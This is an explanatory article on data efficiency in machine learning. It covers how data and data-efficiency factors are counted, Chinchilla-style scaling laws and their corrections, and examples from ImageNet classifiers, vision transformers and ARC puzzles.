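# Data efficiency in deep learning and reinforcement learning: how much progress has come without more training data

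## What counts as data and as data efficiency

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, measures how little data a machine-learning method needs to reach a given level of performance. The term comes up most often in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Both have a reputation for needing a lot of data. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), widely used language models are trained on trillions of words. A person can learn a simple visual concept, such as an unfamiliar written character, from a single example, as Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe note in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

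Deep learning systems have often improved without a matching growth in training data, but that claim can mean several things. Engineers may have used more computation on the same dataset, replaced a large dataset with a smaller and better one, or had the system generate its own training examples. The amount, quality and origin of data are separate matters, and we can conclude little about one from evidence about another.

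### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small research language model may have a billion of them. Training usually starts from random values. A program feeds the network a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the correct answers and computes the loss, which is the average error of the predictions. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle is one gradient step, and one full pass over the training set is an epoch.

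The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each training step, and the batch size sets how many examples contribute to that step. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) that, with a fixed amount of text, larger batches can mean fewer steps. Two networks can therefore process the same data and still be adjusted by different amounts. A network can also overfit, which means that it fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones, so researchers measure the loss on examples that they have kept out of training.

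For a language model the examples are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). During pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything. Over n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a geometric average probability of e^−3, about 5%, for the correct token. Post-training follows, on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding became a new focus in 2024.

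A reinforcement learning agent can start with no dataset. It receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and chooses an action. The environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that records success or failure. One action and the observation that follows make up an environment step, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. These steps are the training data. Because they depend on the agent's choices, an unskilled agent collects mostly examples of unskilled play, and its data change as it improves.

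The same loop can train a language model. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on roughly as much text as a child hears. The language model produces utterances, a separate reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring utterances become more likely. No human writes the utterances, but the loop still depends on human data because the organisers train the reward model on conversations between children and their caregivers.

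### Several counts under one name

At least five different quantities go by the name "amount of data".

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique data | Distinct examples, however often training repeats them | The articles in a text collection |
| Examples processed | Every presentation of an example, repeats included | Ten readings of each article |
| Environment steps | Actions of an agent, each with the observation that follows | Moves in a video game |
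| Human-made examples | Text, labels, demonstrations or ratings from people | Photographs with labels that people chose |
| Generated examples | Material from the system itself or from another model | Rollouts, or articles that a model has rewritten |

The categories overlap. An agent's environment steps, for example, are also data that the system generates. The first two rows cause the most confusion in language modelling. A model that trains for ten epochs on a collection of 100 million tokens processes a billion tokens, of which 100 million are unique. A model that trains for one epoch on a billion different tokens processes just as many but uses ten times as much unique data.

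BabyLM's organisers set separate limits on the size of the training collection and on the total amount a model may read, counting repeats. They measure both in words because one word can produce several tokens. In the main English track, the collection may contain at most 100 million words, and the model may read at most a billion words in all, usually over ten epochs. Charpentier and colleagues introduced the reading limits in 2025, after the previous year's entries had shown that more computation went with better performance. They thought it implausible that a child hears every sentence tens or hundreds of times, and they did not want long training runs to shut out teams with little hardware. They did not limit computation itself, partly because words are easier to count than arithmetic operations. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the reading limits.

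Text generated by a model needs its own counting rule. The earlier challenge did not count text from a model trained only on the BabyLM collection, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. If an entrant uses a helper model trained on other language data, the helper's training text generally counts towards the 100 million words. In the interactive track of 2025, however, an approved outside model could act as teacher, and the count included the words it produced but not the far larger body of text it was trained on. A generated sentence can therefore add nothing to the count, add its own length, or add the whole training set of the model that wrote it, so the meaning of "only 100 million words" depends on which rule applies.

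Robotics has a similar ambiguity. Tucker and colleagues distinguish methods that learn simple tasks from real-world robot data alone from methods that use little real interaction but a large amount of simulated experience. Both reduce wear on the robot, but the second kind needs more computation and upfront work to build the simulator.

### Measuring a gain

A gain that needs no proportional growth in data can take three forms: a better result from the same data, the same result from less data, or the same result sooner. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report all three in *q0*, where they trained language models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million unique tokens of web text. Their baseline was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of eight models, each trained from a different random starting point for 32 epochs, or 256 epochs in total. Their new method, q0, saves many versions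 of a model during a few long training runs and combines them.

With the same 100 million tokens and the same 256 epochs, q0 reached a loss of 3.0034 against the baseline's 3.0476, which is a better result from unchanged data. It matched the baseline's loss after about 56 epochs, so it was also faster, at least when epochs are the measure. Showing that the baseline itself needed less data takes a comparison with an older method and a formula:

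data-efficiency factor = D_old(L) / D_new(L)

Here D_old(L) is the data that the older method needs to reach the loss L, and D_new(L) is what the newer method needs. Mandal and colleagues took as their older method a set of reference language models named nanochat. Those models reached a loss of 3.1257 with 800 million tokens and 3.0462 with a billion. The ensemble's 3.0476 lies between the two, and a straight line between them gives the matching amount of data:

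800 million + 200 million × (3.1257 − 3.0476) / (3.1257 − 3.0462) ≈ 996.5 million tokens

The ensemble used 100 million, so the factor is 996.5 / 100, or about 9.96.

The number depends heavily on the reference, so reporting it to two decimals overstates its precision. A single 1.8-billion-parameter model of the newer design, trained in the ordinary way for one epoch on the same 100 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.802. By the same interpolation, that is a factor of about 2.3 before any repetition or averaging. Four epochs brought the loss to 3.365 and the factor to about 4. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from differences between the newer model and the nanochat models, and the rest comes from many more epochs and the ensemble.

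The factor also depends on the test. Measured by average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, the same ensemble has a factor of 12.2 instead of 9.96, and the factors for the individual benchmarks range from 7.9 to 13.4. Some published factors are extrapolated. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor of 5.17 for a training set of 200 million tokens, but this is an estimate of the limit as the number and size of the models increase. The best ensemble trained in the paper had a factor of 3.75.

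### Saving data and saving computation

The compute multiplier has the same form as the data-efficiency factor, with training computation in place of data:

compute multiplier = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

Researchers count this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) uses the ratio to compare optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, and *LeRoPE* (2026) uses it to compare ways of representing a token's position in a text. Amodei explains the multiplier in terms of money. If $10 million of training produces a model that solves 40% of some coding tasks, a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of that result to $5 million. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses a similar measure, the compute-equivalent gain, for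 techniques that developers add after the main training. This gain is the training computation of a larger model without the technique divided by that of a smaller model that performs about as well with it.

The compute multiplier, like the data multiplier, depends on the reference used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives an example of one series of models whose multiplier grows exponentially when measured against one older architecture but stays constant when measured against another.

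An ensemble's data-efficiency factor and compute multiplier can differ widely. The eight models of Mandal and colleagues processed 25.6 billion tokens in total (256 epochs of 100 million). If a single network of the same size and design could reach the same loss by reading a billion fresh tokens once, it would need about one twenty-sixth of the computation. Compared with that network, the ensemble would have a data-efficiency factor of 10 and a compute multiplier of about 0.04. It would also need more computation for each prediction, because all eight models must run.

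A network can also need less computation while processing more data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares image classifiers by the computation each needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. This computation is the product of the operations per image, the images per epoch and the number of epochs. ShuffleNet needed about 2.2 times as many epochs as MobileNet, but each epoch took so much less computation that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with roughly half the total. Its compute multiplier relative to MobileNet is about 1.9, and its data-efficiency factor in images processed is about 0.46. Hernandez and Brown call the need for fewer epochs "data efficiency". Both networks learned from the same collection of labelled images, ImageNet, so they used the same amount of unique data.

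### Who gains when systems need less data

Interest in data efficiency comes partly from concern about the supply of data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Data efficiency could also affect who is able to build capable systems. Tucker and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who held that China had an advantage in AI partly because the amount of data becomes decisive once computing power and engineering talent pass a threshold. If methods need less data, that advantage should shrink.

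Tucker and colleagues examine this intuition with a simple model and find it only partly right. They treat performance as a function f of the quantity of data d. Performance always rises with more data but eventually flattens. Better data efficiency has two effects in this model. Through the access effect, a given level of performance needs less data, so more organisations can reach it. Through the performance effect, any given dataset yields a better system, which helps the organisations that already hold the most data.

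The access effect matters most where data are scarce or expensive. An ancient language may survive only in a limited number of fragments, and medical tests, chemical experiments and robot time all cost money. Wider access can also enable misuse. Tucker and colleagues mention a system that could make a fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames, and note that a method needing thousands of hours of footage would be much less disruptive. Because defenders also gain better tools, Tucker and colleagues leave the net effect on misuse open.

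Large firms may nevertheless gain more than small ones. An improvement that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with a billion users than for a newcomer. In a market where the best product gets nearly all the customers, an improvement available to everyone does not change the ranking. Small gains near perfection can also be worth a lot. If a system performs a task correctly with probability p, the expected number of successes before its first error is p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases that number from 99 to 999.

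The kind of improvement partly determines how the benefit is divided between people with little data and people with a lot. Transfer learning, in which a system trains on one dataset to do better on another, may act like adding a fixed number c of extra examples, so that performance becomes f(d + c). The data-efficiency factor is then (d + c)/d, which is large for someone with little data and close to 1 for someone with a lot. Better sensors, or a better choice of which examples to collect, may instead make each example as useful as a of the old ones, so that performance becomes f(a × d) and the factor is a for everyone, regardless of how much data they have.

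Tucker and colleagues add that the multiplicative kind raises the value of each further example, which would encourage firms to collect more personal data, but it does not always raise that value. In scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to data and other inputs, the reducible part of the error often falls as d^−α, where d is the amount of data and α > 0. Multiplying the worth of all data by a > 1 then multiplies the value of one more example by a^−α, which is below 1.

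Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same two effects to the cost of computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford it. The largest investors could use the same advances to train even better classifiers and other AI systems. In Pilz and colleagues' model, these investors continue to reach new capabilities first unless performance hits a limit.

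Both analyses are conceptual models and don't measure how any industry responded. Tucker and colleagues also leave the cost of computation out of theirs. This omission changes the answer for methods such as the 256-epoch ensemble, which move the barrier to entry from data to computing power. A hospital or small company with 100 million tokens of text could in principle get the result that once took a billion, but only if it could pay for the extra training.

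## How much performance more data buys

To measure how much data a new method saves, researchers have to know how much the old method would have improved with more data. For neural networks, doubling the training data typically removes well under half of the error, and each further doubling removes less than the one before.

### Early measurements

By 2017 image classifiers had become much larger, but most still learned from about a million labelled images in ImageNet. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 300 million images from a Google collection, in which about a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong, and then adapted it to other tasks. It classified 79.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 77.5% for a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet. Training on about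 250 times as many images raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Object detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. The large collection improved detection by about 3 points for a network with 152 layers, but by only 1.87 points for one with 50.

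Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. They cut each training set into subsets that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each subset, and tested all the models on the same held-out examples. In every field the error followed a power law over a wide range of dataset sizes:

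error = k × m^−b

Here m is the number of training examples, k is a constant, and the exponent b sets how steeply the error falls. With b = 1, twice the data would halve the error. Theorists had suggested 0.5 or 1, but most of the measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35. In speech recognition b was 0.299, so halving the error would take about 10 times the data. In translation b was about 0.128, so it would take about 225 times the data.

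### The Chinchilla formula

Developers of language models usually enlarge the model and the dataset together, so they need a formula with both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

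- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a, the size term, is the extra loss from having a finite model. The fit gave A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b, the data term, is the extra loss from finite training. The fit gave B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

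The training runs used to fit the formula lasted less than one epoch, so D is both the number of tokens processed and the amount of unique data. A model trained with a smaller D therefore sees less unique text and takes fewer gradient steps, and the data term combines the two effects.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula's three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to a loss of about 1.94. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in ability. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only about 3% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against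 Gopher's 60.0%.

The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the results off a published figure, using the position and colour of each point, and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the first fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication had added a further error of about 13% in the data term at 100 billion tokens.

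The re-fit also removed a contradiction between the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the ratio of about 70 that their own constants imply is the best use of computation. The re-fitted constants imply about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) supports the correction with an independent extraction of 115 points. Its estimate of the uncertainty in how model size should grow with computation is more than forty times the published value and close to Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate.

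### How much data halves the data term

Suppose a developer keeps the model size fixed and multiplies the data by k. The data term falls to half when

B/(k × D)^b = ½ × B/D^b

B and D cancel out, which leaves k^b = 2, and therefore

k = 2^(1/b)

With b = 0.28, k is about 12, so halving Chinchilla's data term from 0.16 to 0.08 would take about 17 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. It would also take about 12 times the computation, because training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. The total loss would fall by about 4%. Doubling the tokens would cut the data term by 18% and the total loss by 1.5%.

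k is sensitive to b. With the exponent from the 2024 re-fit, k is only 6.7. Raising that exponent by its standard error of 0.02 gives a k of about 6, and lowering it by the same amount gives about 7.4. In all these cases, the data must grow much faster than the data term shrinks.

### How much data a larger model can save

A larger model reaches the same loss with less data, so developers can save data without inventing anything. The formula puts a limit on the saving. The starting point is a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss for its training computation. Making such a model 1% larger and its dataset 1% smaller leaves the computation almost unchanged. It lowers the size term by about a percent of itself and raises the data term by about b percent of itself. At the optimum these two changes cancel, since otherwise the swap, or its reverse, would improve the model:

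a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together are (1 + b/a) times the data term. If the model now grows without limit, the size term vanishes. A smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss as before when its data term equals the old sum:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

In the re-fit, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.075. A model of unlimited size could reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which is about 7 times fewer. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the factor is about 8.5.

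Fits to other text give results of the same order of magnitude. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) sets the two exponents equal and fits them to results from C4, a collection of web text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) bases its fit on 117 training runs on computer code.

| Fit | a | b | Data needed to halve the data term | Most that model size can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 11.9 times | 8.5 times |
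| The same fit, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 11.4 times | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 6.7 times | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.4853 | 0.2983 | 10.2 times | 5.0 times |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that unlimited model size would cut the data needed by a factor of about ten. He therefore argues that larger models alone cannot match people, who he estimates need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. The constants he cites imply a somewhat smaller saving, but ten is the right order of magnitude.

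The limit depends on starting from a compute-optimal model, as Patel specifies. Many developers train smaller models for longer because these are cheaper to run, and Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model has a large size term, so enlarging it can save more data. With the re-fitted constants, an infinitely large model could in principle match a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens while using about one twenty-ninth of the data. Most of that saving would come from undoing the decision to keep the model small.

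### Comparing a gain with the old curve

A system whose score rises by 50% while its training data grow by 10% may not have become more data-efficient. The two percentages measure different things, and the comparison leaves out model size and computation, which usually grow as well. In the re-fitted formula, making Chinchilla ten times larger lowers its loss by about 0.045 with no new data, while doubling its data lowers the loss by only 0.017. The same method can therefore improve a lot on the same dataset if the model is larger.

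The measured benefit of more data also depends on how errors are counted. Hestness and colleagues scored the same networks on the same images in two ways, by whether the first guess was right and by whether the right label was among the first five guesses. The exponents were 0.309 and 0.488, so doubling the training images removed about 19% of the errors by the first measure and 29% by the second.

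A gain that outpaces data growth is therefore weak evidence of a better method until someone compares it with the old method's curve. To make that comparison, researchers find the D_old of the data-efficiency factor by training the old method with the same computation on several amounts of data and letting its model size change. The same test applies when performance grows more slowly than the data. Slower growth doesn't show that research has stalled, because the exponents are below 1 and performance therefore grows more slowly than the data when developers only give an old method more of it.

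### Moving along, shifting and steepening a curve

When a developer adds data and changes nothing else, D grows in the formula while B and b stay the same, so performance moves along the existing curve.

A better method can shift the curve by lowering B. If it divides B by s, it reaches the same loss at every dataset size as the old method would with s^(1/b) times the data. This factor is the same for small and large datasets, which makes it the multiplicative kind of improvement in Tucker and colleagues' analysis.

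If a method raises b, the curve steepens and the data-efficiency factor grows with the dataset. For example, raising b from 0.28 to 0.35 makes the factor proportional to D^0.25, where D is the amount of data the new method uses, so the factor doubles with every sixteenfold increase in data. Even a modest change in slope would eventually improve data efficiency more than any fixed shift, provided the change persisted as datasets grew.

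In the experiments of Hestness and colleagues, better architectures and optimisers shifted the curve without steepening it. Two quite different language model designs had almost the same exponent, 0.066, and two speech recognition designs shared an exponent of 0.299. Replacing the optimiser in a model that predicts text letter by letter lowered its loss by about 5% at every dataset size. Because that model's curve is so flat, with an exponent of about 0.095, this small improvement had the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as much data.

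More recent methods have also produced shifts. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that their fivefold saving at 200 million tokens will persist with larger datasets. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) trained models on each text twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. They estimate that, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Both estimates come from datasets that are small by current standards, and the slope could still change at larger scales.

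Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for ways to raise the exponents. Hestness and colleagues had found none and suspected that raising them would require changing the dataset itself. Careful pruning of examples has since done better than the power law in some experiments. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are fixed and that researchers should concentrate on the coefficients. Its fit to the Chinchilla results, which does not set the exponents in advance, gives a data exponent of 0.34, close to its proposed value of one third. With an exponent of exactly one third, halving the data term requires eight times as much data.

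Researchers need measurements at several dataset sizes to distinguish a shift from a steeper slope, because at a single size both appear only as a lower loss.

### Where the formula breaks down

The Chinchilla formula adds the size term and the data term, and this has a consequence that experiments can check. The difference in loss between a small dataset D₁ and a larger one D₂ is

B/D₁^b − B/D₂^b

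N cancels out, so extra data should lower the loss of small and large models by the same amount. Xu and colleagues tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They found that extra data lowered the loss more in larger models. A small model cannot use much more data, while a large one has spare capacity and can start memorising its examples. Sun and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image networks, with larger gains from data in the deeper network.

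In extreme cases a larger model does worse. With 200 million tokens and ordinary settings, Kim and colleagues found a higher loss at 1.4 billion parameters than at 600 million. The Chinchilla formula cannot produce this result, because its size term always falls as the model grows. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore adds a term for overfitting that rises with model size and falls with data. Kim and colleagues instead avoided the problem by training with up to about thirty times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The loss then fell steadily with model size, but towards a floor of 3.43 set by the 200 million tokens. At 1.4 billion parameters it was within about 0.04 of that floor.

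Some newer formulas make size and data interact at all scales. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the two terms to a further power, here called k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates k at about 0.41 for its own training runs, and finds that this form predicts the loss of a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model better than the Chinchilla formula does. In one set of tests in *Skaling*, the extrapolation error for larger datasets was 0.88, against 1.98 for the Chinchilla formula. For the most distant extrapolations, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

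The interaction could considerably reduce the saving from unlimited model size. The condition for a compute-optimal model stays the same, so the saving is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b), but a and b are now exponents inside the brackets and can be larger. For example, if k is 0.41 and the loss of a very large model falls as D^−0.35, b must be about 0.85. If a equals b, the saving is then only a little over twofold. These values are illustrative, not a published fit, but they show that Patel's factor of ten depends on the additive form as well as on the constants.

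*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also advises against relying on the formula far outside the range of the original experiments. It finds that the formula describes the Chinchilla results well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. Predicting the loss of an infinitely large model is the most extreme extrapolation of this kind. The estimated floor, meaning the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, also depends on the choice of formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, the Chinchilla formula gives a floor of about 0.22, while Farseer, a more flexible formula whose exponents vary with model size, fits slightly better and gives a floor of zero.

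Fitting a more flexible formula requires more varied experiments. If every training run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and a fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that adding an interaction term makes this worse, because three effects then have to be separated using the same runs, instead of two.

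## Better and faster results from unchanged datasets

When a training set stays the same for years, new data cannot explain the gains that researchers make on it. In computer vision, the standard ImageNet competition set has stayed the same since 2012. It contains 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of 50,000 held-out photographs for which a network's top-ranked category is correct.

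### ImageNet accuracy since AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that AlexNet scored 59.3% on ImageNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Later networks scored much higher after training only on the same photographs. ResNet-50 reached about 76% in 2015, using shortcuts that carry signals past layers and make very deep networks trainable. EfficientNet-B7, whose basic design came from an automated search, reached 84.3% in 2019. Kaiming He and colleagues reported 87.8% in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). They hid three quarters of each photograph, trained a network to fill in the missing parts, and then trained it to predict the labels.

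The share of wrong first guesses fell from 40.7% to 12.2%. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.309 for this kind of error, which implies that the same reduction from data alone would take about 50 times as many photographs.

Almost everything except the dataset grew, though. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for about 90 passes through the photographs, in crops of 224 by 224 pixels. The network that reached 87.8% had roughly ten times as many parameters and trained for 1,600 passes on filling in hidden parts of the photographs. It also used images of 448 by 448 pixels, which gave it more detail to learn from. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) isolated the effect of the training procedure by keeping the ResNet-50 design and 224-pixel images. A better recipe and up to 600 passes raised accuracy to 80.4%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*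 (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates the separate contributions of data, computation and methods.

More data still helps. Yu, Wang and colleagues reached 91.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in *CoCa* (2022) with a model first trained on billions of images from other sources.

A decade of tuning against the same 50,000 test photographs could also have inflated the scores. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had only fitted their networks to the old photographs, the gains should have been smaller on the new ones. In *Identifying Statistical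 Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected, leaving 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The progress up to 2019 therefore looks real, although these tests do not cover later networks.

### Vision transformers with and without extra images

AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. They slide small filters across the image, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels needs nine weights per colour channel and applies them at about 50,000 positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The design assumes that nearby pixels in a photograph are related and that an object stays the same object when it moves. A network without these assumptions has to learn them from examples.

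Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and processes them like the words of a sentence. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. They pretrained it on three collections and then measured its accuracy on ImageNet:

| Pretraining images | ViT-Base, 86 million parameters | ViT-Large, 307 million parameters |
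|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million (a larger ImageNet collection) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (a Google collection) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained only on ImageNet, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than good convolutional networks. Transformers seemed to need tens or hundreds of millions of images to make up for lacking the structure built into convolutional networks.

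Within months, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the same 86-million-parameter design to 83.1% accuracy using only ImageNet. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, they name the model DeiT and report training it in under three days on one computer. Most of the gain came from a better training recipe that made heavy use of augmentation, which alters the training images while keeping the labels correct. The program crops, mirrors and recolours photographs, erases parts of them, or blends two photographs and gives the blend a share of each label.

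Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of existing photographs, so that it learns which changes to ignore. Without these copies, it would need many more examples to learn the same thing. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already used crops and mirror images to multiply AlexNet's training set by 2,048, though they noted that the copies depend heavily on one another. The method relies on a person knowing which changes are harmless, since mirroring a photograph of a dog still leaves a dog, but mirroring a letter b makes it look like a d.

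Touvron and colleagues also used distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The teacher was a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 82.9%. The student learned to match both the label and the teacher's output for each altered image. The teacher's output can correct the label, for example when cropping has removed the labelled object. Convolutional teachers worked better than transformer teachers, probably because training on their outputs transferred some of their built-in assumptions to the student. Distillation raised the student's accuracy to 84.5%, and longer training raised it to 85.2%.

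DeiT thus beat the ViT-Base trained on 303 million images, about 240 times as many as DeiT used. But ViT-Base had almost stopped improving with data, gaining only 0.2 points when its training set grew from 14 million to 303 million images, so a data-efficiency factor of 240 would be misleading. The largest ViT did benefit from the extra images and reached 88.6%, which DeiT did not match.

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *How to train your ViT?* that augmentation and regularisation (measures against overfitting), combined with more computation, could match the effect of about ten times as much training data.

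### A small model for ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that test whether a system can infer a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle demonstrates a transformation with two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The IT company Cognizant trained a transformer with 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC-related data only. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor.

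As in image classification, built-in structure and augmentation reduce the need for data. The model receives each cell with its row, column and grid number, so it does not have to work out the layout from a string of colours. The training program also recolours, rotates, reflects and scales the grids in ways that preserve the rule. With ten colours and eight rotations and reflections, a single puzzle has up to 10! × 8, or about 29 million, variants. These variants all follow the same rule, so they are far less useful for training than 29 million different puzzles.

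At test time, the system solves several transformed versions of a puzzle, reverses the transformations, and ranks the answers. Cognizant also changed the training task from predicting one cell at a time to predicting four cells ahead, which raised the result from about 70% to 76%.

The model scored 76% with two answers allowed per puzzle, on a public evaluation set that developers can study while designing their systems. Its training data included the demonstration pairs from those puzzles, though not the answers, so applying the same method to a new set would require further training on that set's demonstration pairs. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model solved only about 17% of the puzzles, and an ensemble of eight models solved about 22%.

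Cognizant compares the 76% with the scores of much larger language models, but the best of those models have since scored much higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model has a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Such models were trained on vast amounts of text and can do many other tasks. The small model shows how well a narrow system can perform with little data when its designers know the form of the problem in advance.

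### The computation needed for AlexNet's accuracy

Progress on a fixed dataset can also mean reaching an old result with less computation. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing hardware, would have cut the cost of a given computation 11-fold.

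Their figures divide the gain into fewer epochs and less computation per epoch. The factors multiply, apart from rounding:

| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in computation per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times (an increase) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

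EfficientNet-B0 matched AlexNet after about four epochs instead of 90, which saved repetition but no unique data.

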